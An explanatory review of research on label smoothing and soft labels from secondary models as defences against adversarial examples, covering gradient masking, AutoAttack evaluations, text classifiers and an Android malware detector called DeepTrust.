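The best soft labels added 2 percentage points to the robust accuracy of a network that already had adversarial training. With a stronger form of adversarial training on CIFAR-100, they raised robust accuracy from 28.86% to 31.13%. Chen and Lee did not show that the labels protect a network without adversarial training.

At T = 15, the network resisted almost all of the attacks used in its own training, yet AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Chen and Lee identify this as gradient masking. The jump in ordinary accuracy fits that explanation, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and here it had apparently stopped working. Keeping the new network's temperature fixed therefore did not prevent masking when the labels became too soft. DeepTrust's first network also combined soft labels with adversarial training,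 at λ = 0.5, so it would be worth testing with AutoAttack too.

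## Does ordinary label smoothing withstand stronger attacks?

Image networks trained with uniform smoothing keep much of their accuracy under the usual gradient attacks, but improved versions of those attacks fool them on nearly every image. On text, smoothing also gives a small amount of protection against attacks that use no gradients. The Android attack doesn't use gradients either, so the text results are the closer comparison.

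### Early results on images

Goibert and Dohmatob trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The table gives the accuracy of a small network on MNIST under BIM, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

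| Training | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 99.0% | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Uniform smoothing, λ = 0.005 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Uniform smoothing, λ = 0.1 | 99.0% | 94.2% | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Uniform smoothing, λ = 0.4 | 98.6% | 94.2% | 39.8% | 16.5% |
| Adversarial training | 98.2% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |

At λ = 0.005, the correct digit has a label of 0.995 instead of 1. This change raised accuracy from 0% to 81.5% under the largest attack (ε = 0.4). Doubling ε from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered that network's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but lowered the adversarially trained network's by 44. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could make all the digits identical by turning every pixel mid-grey, so if 81.5% were the true accuracy at ε = 0.4, it would have to fall to about chance by ε = 0.5. More likely, BIM stalled and failed to find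 the stronger attacks that the larger ε allowed.

Smoothing gave much less robustness against Carlini and Wagner's attack. At λ = 0.4, it raised accuracy from 2.6% to 5.8% on MNIST and from 3.1% to 4.4% on SVHN. The gain was larger for a deeper network on CIFAR-10, from 1.5% to 15.9%. But Goibert and Dohmatob say in a footnote that, because of the computing time, they ran the attack for too few iterations on the SVHN network and the deeper CIFAR-10 one, and that more iterations would have broken both. They also write that smoothing always made networks more robust than ordinary training, but their figures include exceptions. Under DeepFool, for example, accuracy on SVHN fell from 3.1% with hard labels to 0.7% at λ = 0.4.

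### An attempt to replace adversarial training

Adversarial training with a strong attack can take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training, so a faster substitute would be useful. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) proposed smoothing the labels and adding random Gaussian noise to the training images. They also tried logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly. They credit the first use of smoothing as a defence to Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, who tried it in 2016 as a low-compute replacement for defensive distillation.

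Without the noise, MNIST networks trained with smoothing at λ = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with ε = 0.3. Unlike BIM, this attack started with a random step away from the image. Shafahi and colleagues also measured the gap between the logits and how steeply it changes with the input, which together determine roughly how much an attacker has to change the image. Smoothing reduced the slope, but it reduced the gap slightly more, so robustness fell a little.

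They argue that smoothing flattens the network's response only close to the training images, and that training on noisy images extends the flat region. With noise and λ = 0.2, accuracy on MNIST rose from 0% to 76.8%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the loss used in the attack. The next table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, first with the usual cross-entropy loss and then with a loss computed directly from the logits.

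| Training | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (λ = 0.95) and noise | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The smoothed network beats adversarial training by 8 points in one column and loses by 6 in the other. The network with squeezed logits was more robust at first, but nine random restarts lowered its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training was more robust against such strong attacks, but recommended their method for its speed and higher accuracy on unaltered images.

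*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reported that logit squeezing made it hard for gradient attacks to find inputs that fool the network, but didn't make the network robust. It recommended many restarts and a systematic search over the attack's settings. In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) examined smoothing combined with noise and concluded that the combination doesn't increase robustness. They used black-box attacks to check whether a network's gradients are useful to an attacker, and measured how sharply its loss curves around an input. By their measure, some supposedly robust models performed up to 32% worse than earlier evaluations had indicated.

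A common check for gradient masking is to let the attack change every pixel to any value. If accuracy doesn't then fall to zero, the attack is failing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for voting, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under such an unlimited attack. Even AutoAttack's version of PGD failed this check when it used the cross-entropy loss. But passing the check proves little, because the networks that Shafahi and colleagues tested fell to 0% and their accuracy under limited attacks still turned out to be overestimated.

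### Breaking a smoothed network on CIFAR-10

Fu and colleagues tested uniform smoothing in the most detail. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network at λ = 0.9 and compared it with two adversarially trained networks, one trained with PGD and the other with TRADES. The attacker could change each pixel by up to ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothing, λ = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
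| None | 94.7% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.0% | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.8% | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps, using logits | 74.1% | 50.7% | 53.7% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.0% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| AutoAttack's improved PGD | 6.9% | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| PGD with diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.1% | 52.7% |
| PGD examples from an unsmoothed network | 8.2% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

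Stronger attacks remove almost all of the apparent robustness gained from label smoothing. Under ordinary PGD, the smoothed network has about 75% accuracy, compared with 0% for an unsmoothed network, and does far better than either adversarially trained network. The stronger attacks lower the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by only a few points.

Fu and colleagues label one column "AA", for AutoAttack, but ran only one of its four attacks, the version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its step size automatically. Running all four could only lower the 6.9%. In the last row, the figure for TRADES is higher than that network's accuracy on unaltered images. Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but the transfer test may have used a different selection of images.

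They also tried Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which limits the total (Euclidean) change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.8% when the attack started from the image under attack and 8.5% when it started from a black image. The starting point changed the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by less than 2 percentage points.

### Why the gradient search fails

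Fu and colleagues trace the problem to how smoothing limits the logits. Let M_i be the correct class's logit minus the logit of wrong class i. For a task with K classes, the loss on a smoothed label is

log(1 + Σ e^(−M_i)) + (λ/K) Σ M_i,

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the penalty from Goibert and Dohmatob's theorem, written in terms of margins. If all the margins are equal, the total is lowest when each of them is

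m = ln(1 + K(1 − λ)/λ).

With ten classes, this gives a margin of 4.5 at λ = 0.1 and 0.75 at λ = 0.9, where the ideal network gives the correct class a probability of 19% and each wrong class 9%.

Small margins alone don't prevent an attack. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves just as far when the slopes are small. It fails only if the slopes point the wrong way. In defensive distillation, by contrast, the gradients had rounded to zero, and attacking the logits avoided this problem. Here, switching the attack from cross-entropy to the logits lowered accuracy only from 74.8% to 74.1%.

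The equal probabilities may explain part of the misdirection. An attack that maximises cross-entropy pushes each wrong logit up in proportion to that class's probability. If an ordinary network shown a cat gives nearly all the wrong-class probability to "dog", the attack mainly raises the "dog" logit. In an ideal network at λ = 0.9, all nine wrong classes have the same probability, so the attack pushes towards all of them at once and may reach none. The MultiTargeted attack, which aims at one wrong class per restart, lowered accuracy to 25%. A two-class malware detector has only one wrong class, so this source of misdirection doesn't apply to it.

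Fu and colleagues describe the result as an attack that settles in poor local solutions, where every small step lowers the loss but the network's answer is still correct. In their example, where the input is a single number, smoothing moves the points where two logits cross further apart, so an attacker who follows the falling logit of the correct class may find no crossing within the permitted range. They acknowledge that they don't know why smoothing changes networks this way.

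In a different derivation, Naseer, Khan and colleagues argue that smoothed labels always produce weaker training gradients, which leaves the loss smooth near the training images and hides the useful directions from an attacker. The claim about weaker gradients is wrong for confident predictions. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit has a magnitude of 0.01 with a hard label, but 0.49 with a label of 0.5. The loss may still be smoother near the training images, but their argument doesn't prove it.

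A search that gets stuck in poor local solutions can escape in three ways:

- **Restarts** give the attack several paths. If each run had an independent 20% chance of fooling the network on some image, twenty runs would succeed almost 99% of the time. Diversified starts work better than random ones because the attack first moves to places where the network's logits differ widely.
- **Larger steps** can carry the attack past a small bump in the loss. Ten steps of ε/5 lowered the smoothed network's accuracy to 64.0%, but twenty steps of ε/10 left it at 74.8%. A longer attack would normally do at least as well as a shorter one. Fu and colleagues also built their own attack and found that larger steps made it much stronger against the smoothed network.
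- **Transfer** avoids the smoothed network's gradients altogether. PGD on an ordinary network produced altered images that left the smoothed network with 8.2% accuracy.

The transfer result is the clearest evidence of gradient masking. PGD, with full access to the smoothed network, failed to fool it on 74.8% of the test images, while adversarial images built without access to it failed on only 8.2%. So for at least 66.6% of the test images, there was an altered version within the limit that fools the network, but PGD did not find one.

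### Why λ = 0.9 is a poor choice

Fu and colleagues chose λ = 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Smoothing began to help noticeably above λ = 0.3. But 20 small steps was one of the settings at which PGD performed worst against smoothing, so 0.9 is the λ at which this attack failed most often. The same network had 0.15% accuracy under a better attack. Fu and colleagues didn't run the stronger attacks at other values of λ, so their results don't show which value is best, or whether any value helps.

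The best λ was different in other experiments. Under BIM on MNIST, it was 0.005, the smallest value in the table above. On Android apps, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues found that 0.1 and 0.2 helped and that high values made the network less robust. The data and networks also differ, but the spread is large enough to suggest that a value chosen for one setting may not work well in another.

With blended labels, setting λ = 0.9 would also make the forest's score outweigh the true label. For example, a malicious app that the forest scores at 0.30 would have a label of only 0.37.

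### Smoothing combined with adversarial training

DeepTrust's strongest network used both blended labels and adversarial training, so it matters whether masking can still occur when the two are combined. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that it can when the adversarial training uses a weak attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a large random step followed by a single step of FGSM. With hard labels, this network had 0% accuracy under PGD, but raising λ to 0.75 increased its accuracy to about 75%.

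To test whether the gain was real, they built an attack guided by a second network whose gradients are known to be useful. At each step, the attack searches for a change to the image that moves the target's logits towards the guide's logits for the altered image and away from the target's logits for the original image. It also uses the guide's logits to rescale the target's. The next table shows the accuracy of larger CIFAR-10 networks, all trained with smoothing, under PGD and under the guided attack.

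| Adversarial training method | λ | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.75 | 93.4% | 72.9% | 29.7% |
| Feature Scattering | 0.5 | 90.0% | 68.6% | 40.9% |
| PGD | 0.5 | 86.2% | 46.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 0.5 | 86.0% | 53.1% | 51.9% |

The Feature Scattering defence combines adversarial training with heavy smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the guided attack reduced its accuracy from 42.0% to 1.1%, and the single-step method's accuracy from 39.5% to 1.6%. Naseer and colleagues note that Feature Scattering generally passes the standard checks for masking, such as comparing single-step and multi-step attacks.

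When the adversarial training used a multi-step attack, smoothing caused little or no masking, but it didn't help much either. Without smoothing, accuracy under the guided attack was 44.0% after PGD training and 52.8% after TRADES. Smoothing at λ = 0.5 raised one of these figures by 0.7 points and lowered the other by 0.9.

Researchers now mostly use soft labels to improve adversarial training, not to replace it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes several such methods, including some that take the soft labels from a second model. These methods raise the best robust accuracy and reduce robust overfitting, in which a network's resistance to attacks on new images declines late in training. According to the paper, researchers still lack a unified explanation of why the methods work.

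DeepTrust's first network falls between the single-step and multi-step methods, because its training updated the weights each time it revised the altered features. The image results therefore don't show whether blended labels at λ = 0.5 caused masking in that network.

Attacks that use only a model's scores avoid gradient masking in the narrow sense, but they can also overestimate robustness because their search can fail. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, left Feature Scattering with 59.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries. With help from the guide network, it lowered accuracy to 41.2% after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, the same help reduced accuracy from 24.7% to 1.0%.

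### Text classifiers

Text resembles Android features more closely than images do, because an attacker has to replace whole words and can't make arbitrarily small changes. In *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers based on the language model BERT, some with hard labels and others with uniform smoothing at λ = 0.45. Smoothing hardly changed accuracy on unaltered text.

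Two of the four attacks use only the model's outputs. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the classification and replaces them with synonyms, while BAE gets its replacements from another language model. The other two, SemAttack and Gradient-based Attack, use the model's gradients. The table gives each attack's success rate with hard labels and then with smoothing, so a larger drop means more protection.

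| Task | TextFooler (no gradients) | BAE (no gradients) | SemAttack (gradients) | Gradient-based Attack (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.4% → 88.9% | 57.1% → 53.4% | 86.4% → 54.1% | 98.4% → 82.9% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 99.3% → 92.9% | 55.4% → 45.1% | 93.6% → 36.2% | 99.9% → 87.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 88.3% → 77.5% | 74.8% → 62.8% | 52.7% → 30.5% | 98.6% → 68.9% |
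| Logical relations (SNLI) | 96.5% → 96.2% | 75.0% → 74.8% | 99.1% → 91.9% | 96.1% → 86.4% |

On average, smoothing lowered the success rate by 23 points for attacks that use gradients and by 6 points for those that don't. Gradient masking could explain much of the 23-point drop. Yang and colleagues don't report the tests that exposed masking on images, such as transferring attacks from an unsmoothed model.

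Gradient masking can't explain the 6 points. On AG News, the drops in TextFooler's and BAE's success rates are about six times their standard error, so they are unlikely to come from the choice of test texts. When the model was trained with smoothed labels, successful TextFooler attacks on the film reviews also changed the meaning slightly more and produced less natural sentences. But the benefit was uneven, and almost zero on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With ALBERT, a related model, smoothing lowered TextFooler's success on AG News by 21 points but raised BAE's success on the film reviews from 60.2% to 65.0%.

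*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports that rescaling a model's logits can also mislead attacks that use only its scores. On film reviews, making a model extremely overconfident raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. When the attacker restored normal confidence before searching, accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

Smoothing lowers confidence, though, and low confidence had much less effect. Reducing the model's confidence to almost exactly 50% raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 21.0% and didn't improve accuracy under BAE. Smoothing at λ = 0.45 lowers confidence far less, so low confidence alone is unlikely to explain the 6 points, although Yang and colleagues didn't rescale their models' logits to check.

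Part of the gain may therefore be real, and it is similar in size to the 7-point fall in the attack's success rate on Android apps at 25 changes. Yang and colleagues got their gain without a second model, and on AG News they got most of it at λ = 0.1. Softer labels alone could therefore plausibly have produced the Android gain, with the forest's predictions adding little.

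## Does the secondary model need to be robust itself?

The secondary model doesn't have to be robust, but in image studies a robust one usually works better. An ordinary one has raised robust accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. The image studies combine soft labels with adversarial training, so their networks are already fairly robust. The small Android network with blended labels had no adversarial training, and its labels came from a random forest, a kind of model that proved easy to evade.

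The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack unless the text says otherwise.

### Ordinary and robust secondary models compared

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) made the most direct comparison in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*. They trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10 images that PGD had altered by up to 8/255 per pixel. They used the usual blended label, except that the secondary model scored the altered image instead of the original. Robust accuracy was 46.99% with hard labels, 44.63% with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 as the secondary model, and 47.66% with an adversarially trained one.

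Those two secondary models had different values of λ, so the table also includes results at matching values. The weakly robust secondary model was adversarially trained with perturbations of only 2/255.

| Secondary model | λ | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.22% | 46.99% | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 86.28% | 44.63% | 61.90% | 21.23% |
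| Ordinary | 0.6 | 86.22% | 39.80% | 62.09% | 19.56% |
| Weakly robust | 0.5 | 86.25% | 46.13% | 61.64% | 22.33% |
| Robust | 0.5 | 83.13% | 47.33% | 57.74% | 23.59% |
| Robust | 0.75 | 82.70% | 47.66% | 56.87% | 24.61% |

At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the robust secondary model outperformed the ordinary one by 2.7 points. The standard deviations over four training runs were 0.13 and 0.61 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The robust model outperformed hard labels by at most 0.7 points, and Maroto and colleagues don't report how much the hard-label result varied between runs.

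Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 with the ordinary secondary model lowered the score by almost 5 points, probably because a confident mistake can then outweigh the true label. For example, if the secondary model gives an altered photograph of a cat a probability of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat", the blended label at λ = 0.5 is 0.515 for "cat" and 0.475 for "dog". At λ = 0.6, it is 0.418 for "cat" and 0.57 for "dog", so the network trains towards the attacker's answer.

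An ordinary model makes far fewer mistakes on the original images than on the altered ones. In a variant where an ordinary secondary model scored only the original images, robust accuracy was 46.11% to 46.49%, less than a percentage point below the result with hard labels. The variant also used a different loss function, which could account for some of the improvement. Averaging the predictions of four ordinary networks also raised robust accuracy at λ = 0.5, from 44.63% to 45.64%, even though they scored the altered images.

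On CIFAR-100, an ordinary secondary model at λ = 0.5 improved robustness by 1.6 points. Maroto and colleagues attribute the better results on this dataset to its many similar classes, because the secondary model's probabilities show which classes resemble each other. A malware detector with two classes can't benefit from this information.

They also ran a two-class experiment on the cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. With an ordinary secondary model, the network was robust at small values of λ but not at large ones. With a robust secondary model, λ = 0.3 gave the largest increase in the probability of the correct class. They give no AutoAttack results for this experiment, but it suggests that an ordinary secondary model is safest at a low λ when there are only two classes.

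### Why adversarial training overfits to hard labels

Soft labels help adversarial training partly by reducing robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on new images late in training. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its robust accuracy fell from 48.81% at the best checkpoint (the saved weights that did best under PGD) to 43.19% at the end. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.52% to 83.77% over the same period, so someone tracking only that figure would miss the decline.

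*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes the problem to inaccurate labels. Adversarial training gives each altered image the original's hard label, even though the alteration can make the image more ambiguous. Suppose an altered picture, judged only by what it shows, has a 90% chance of being a cat. The accurate label is then 0.9, and training with a label of 1 has the same effect as mislabelling one such picture in ten. A large network can fit the wrong labels by memorising individual images, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

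To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network still overfitted when the changes were fairly large, such as 16/255. Random noise of up to 80/255 made the task about as hard but caused no overfitting. Overfitting therefore seems to require changes that push an image towards another class.

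They also prove that, under certain conditions, a network with enough adversarial training gives probabilities close to the true ones for altered images. This is a reason to take soft labels from a robust model, since an ordinary model's probabilities can be badly wrong on the same images.

The argument is weaker for malware. Adding harmless features to a malicious app doesn't make it less malicious, so a copied label of 1 is still correct for the altered app. The label would be too confident only if some benign apps had nearly the same features as the altered app, so that the features alone weren't enough to tell whether it was malicious.

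### Labels from a robust model

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSLAD, a method that uses no hard labels, which corresponds to λ = 1. The secondary model scores the original image, and the network is trained to match those probabilities on both the original and an altered version. The secondary model was a large network trained with TRADES, and its own robust accuracy was 53.08%.

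They then kept the method but replaced the labels, first with uniformly smoothed labels and then with an ordinary network's predictions. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with those of two standard methods that use hard labels.

| Training | No attack | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, hard labels | 83.38% | 45.83% | 43.64% |
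| TRADES, hard labels | 81.93% | 49.23% | 49.27% |
| RSLAD, uniform smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| RSLAD, ordinary network's predictions | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| RSLAD, robust network's predictions | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The three RSLAD rows are the only ones that differ solely in their labels. Training on the robust network's predictions beat uniform smoothing by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint and 7.4 at the last, with almost no overfitting. Training on the ordinary network's predictions did 5 points worse than uniform smoothing, which needs no second model. Zi and colleagues point out that an ordinary network puts most of its probability on the correct class, so these labels were close to hard labels.

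But Chen and Lee's low-temperature distillation also took its labels from an ordinary network, and those labels raised robust accuracy by up to 2 points. A robust secondary model is therefore not strictly necessary. The two studies used different networks and training methods, so it isn't clear why their results disagree. Part of the reason may be that Chen and Lee's best labels came from a higher temperature, which made them less like hard labels.

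Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used two secondary models, one adversarially trained and one ordinary. According to AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, their loss is a weighted sum of the usual adversarial training loss and a distillation loss from each secondary model. They also averaged the main model's weights over the later part of training. Together, these changes raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across several datasets. Chen and colleagues used transfer attacks to check that gradient masking wasn't responsible.

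More recent methods also rely mostly on robust models to label altered images. In *DARD* (2025), a large robust network labels both original and altered images. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses two secondary models, an ordinary network to label the original images and a robust one to label the altered images. The method in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) trains on both attacks against the new network and separate altered images chosen to suit the secondary model. It had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the methods compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

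### When the secondary model is a running average of the network

Training a robust secondary model beforehand adds a lot of computation. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues use a running average of the network's own weights as the secondary model. After each training step, the new average is 99.5% the old average and 0.5% the current weights. This model is poor early in training, so λ starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.95 as the model improves. On CIFAR-10, the model's temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, which gradually sharpens its probabilities.

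A λ this high would let the secondary model's mistakes outweigh the true label. The method therefore reduces λ separately for each image i:

λ_i = λ − (highest probability − correct class's probability),

with any negative result set to 0. If the secondary model gets the image right, the two probabilities are the same and λ doesn't change.

Suppose λ is 0.9, and the secondary model gives a photograph of a cat 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for everything else. The gap between "dog" and "cat" is 0.2, so λ_i is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The label for "cat" is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51, and the label for "dog" is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If λ had stayed at 0.9, "dog" would have had the higher value, with 0.45 against 0.37 for "cat".

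The rule always keeps the correct class on top. If the gap is d and λ_i is above 0, the correct class leads the predicted one in the label by

1 − λ_i(1 + d) = (1 − λ)(1 + d) + d²,

which is positive whenever λ is below 1. If λ_i is 0, the label is simply the hard label.

The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 with hard labels and then with these soft labels.

| Dataset and training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
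|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 48.81% → 50.38% | 43.19% → 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% → 51.02% | 48.17% → 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.95% → 26.87% | 19.66% → 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% → 26.42% | 23.78% → 25.15% |

The gains are 0.9 to 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and 1.4 to 4.6 points at the last, so anyone who already stops training at the best checkpoint can expect only the smaller gains.

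Weight averaging alone provides part of that benefit. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, using the averaged weights as the final network raised robust accuracy from 48.81% to 49.93%, and adding soft labels raised it to 50.85%. When Wu and colleagues also used adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights during training to make the network more stable, soft labels raised robust accuracy only from 50.72% to 51.18%.

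They also tried fixed values of λ and the temperature. An infinite temperature makes the secondary model's probabilities equal, so it gives uniform smoothing. Robustness was best with a moderately high λ and a suitable temperature, and changing both during training improved it further. They cite a 2021 paper by Pang and others as evidence that mild uniform smoothing can also make networks more robust, but warn that too much can cause gradient masking. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, uniform smoothing made almost no difference to networks that had multi-step adversarial training. Soft labels that depend on the image seem to work better in adversarial training than uniform ones, provided the secondary model is good enough.

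The per-image rule would behave very differently with the Android forest. At λ = 0.2, a malicious app that the forest scores at 0.30 has a gap of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which reduces λ_i to 0 and returns the app's label from 0.86 to 1. The rule would set λ_i to 0 for every malicious app the forest scores below 0.4 and every benign app it scores above 0.6, which are the apps whose labels ordinary blending softens most.

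With an unweighted loss, the rule isn't needed at λ = 0.2 because no blended label can cross 0.5. At DeepTrust's λ of 0.5, the rule would give the same malicious app a label of 0.93 instead of 0.65. It wouldn't prevent many of the false positives that class weights can cause, because they involve benign apps that the forest scores below 0.5, and the rule leaves λ unchanged for those apps.

### Softer labels for harder examples

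Other researchers soften labels most for the examples that a network finds hard. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that adversarial training fits these examples only by memorising their labels. They measured the difficulty of each CIFAR-10 training image by how often the network misclassified it during training. Soon after they lowered the learning rate at the 100th pass, the network began to classify the 10,000 hardest images correctly under attack, and its robustness on new images fell.

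Removing those images from training raised robust accuracy on the test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. (These figures may come from a weaker attack than AutoAttack.) But removing the hard images also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%, and deciding how many to remove is difficult. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images and apply uniform smoothing with a λ that increases with difficulty.

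Blending with a forest does something similar, since the apps that are hardest for the forest to classify get the softest labels. However, these labels reflect how hard an unattacked app is for the forest, whereas Lee and colleagues measure how hard an image is for the network being trained.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, show why this difference could matter. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of adversarial training. Under attack, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images, even when each network was at its most robust. With a larger network, the number fell to 1,559. ResNet-18 therefore fails on most of these images because it is too small to learn to classify them robustly, not because they are mislabelled or hopelessly blurred.

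If a large secondary model is confident about such an image, the small network can match its confidence only by memorising irrelevant details. If the secondary model is uncertain, the small network has less pressure to memorise. Lee and Chung tested five distillation methods with one confident and one uncertain secondary model, both robust. On the images that small networks couldn't learn, the confident model's average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) was 0.059, roughly the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 99% probability. The uncertain model's average was 1.882, and the maximum, when all ten classes are equally likely, is 2.30.

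With the confident model, the new networks averaged 40.68% robust accuracy and lost 7.2 points to overfitting. With the uncertain model, which Chen and Lee had trained on softened labels, they averaged 50.59% and lost 0.5 points. The two models also differ in size and training, so uncertainty may not explain the whole 10-point gap. But across a larger collection of public models, the secondary model's uncertainty on the hard images predicted how robust the new network would be, and the secondary model's own robustness was negatively correlated with the new network's.

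Zi and colleagues had seen part of this pattern in 2021, when they tested six secondary models of increasing size. The new network's robustness rose at first and then fell, peaking when the secondary model was about 4.5 times the new network's size. So beyond a certain point, making the secondary model more robust doesn't help, and it can hurt if the model also becomes more confident.

Lee and Chung also prove a version of this result for a simplified network with two layers and two classes. In the proof, some examples have a feature that the network cannot represent. A secondary model that gives those examples a probability of exactly 0.5 leads to a robust network, while one that is correct and confident about them leads to a network that an attacker can fool about half the time. Both secondary models are themselves robust, so the proof doesn't show that uncertainty from an easily fooled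 model would be as useful.

### What a random forest could contribute

A forest might give middling scores to the right apps, those that the network can't learn to classify robustly, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues didn't test whether it does. If the forest scored the apps it was trained on, it would lose much of its uncertainty and behave more like the confident secondary model.

When a detector also has adversarial training, it matters whether the forest scores the original app or the altered one. Suppose the forest gives a malicious app 0.9 before the attack and 0.1 afterwards. At λ = 0.5, scoring the original produces a label of 0.95, and scoring the altered app produces 0.55. Raising λ above about 0.56 would put the second label on the benign side. The image results support scoring the original, because an ordinary secondary model did much less damage that way.

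The losses that ordinary secondary models caused on CIFAR-10 are compatible with the 5-point gain on Android apps at 25 changes. The CIFAR-10 networks had already been adversarially trained, and a fooled secondary model could partly undo the benefit of that training. The Android network trained with hard labels had much less robustness to lose.

It is less clear whether a robust secondary model would help a detector that has no adversarial training. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which distillation on unaltered images alone gave networks most of a secondary model's robustness. But Maroto and colleagues write that such distillation doesn't seem to transfer robustness.

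The image studies also suggest how much robustness soft labels might add. In experiments by Zi and colleagues, PGD training with hard labels raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 45.83%. Soft labels usually added 1 to 4 points to adversarial training at the best checkpoint. The gains could be smaller for malware detection, which has only two classes.

An adversarially trained network would be a natural replacement for the forest. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues had already trained two small ones that were much harder to evade than the forest they tested on its own. Either could have supplied the labels for a new network, but no one has published a test of this on Android malware.

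## How should a detector trained on blended labels be tested?

A detector trained on blended labels should be tested against several kinds of attack, including at least one designed specifically against the defence. It should also be compared with networks trained on labels that are equally soft but made without a second model. The one published test used a single attack that was not adapted to the defence.

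### Was the DeepTrust attack adaptive?

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran the benchmark's own genetic search, which works the same way on every detector. The search used the scores of the network under attack to choose its changes, but nobody adjusted the procedure for blended labels or the cascade. The attack was therefore not adaptive by the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which requires the attacker to build the attack after seeing the complete defence.

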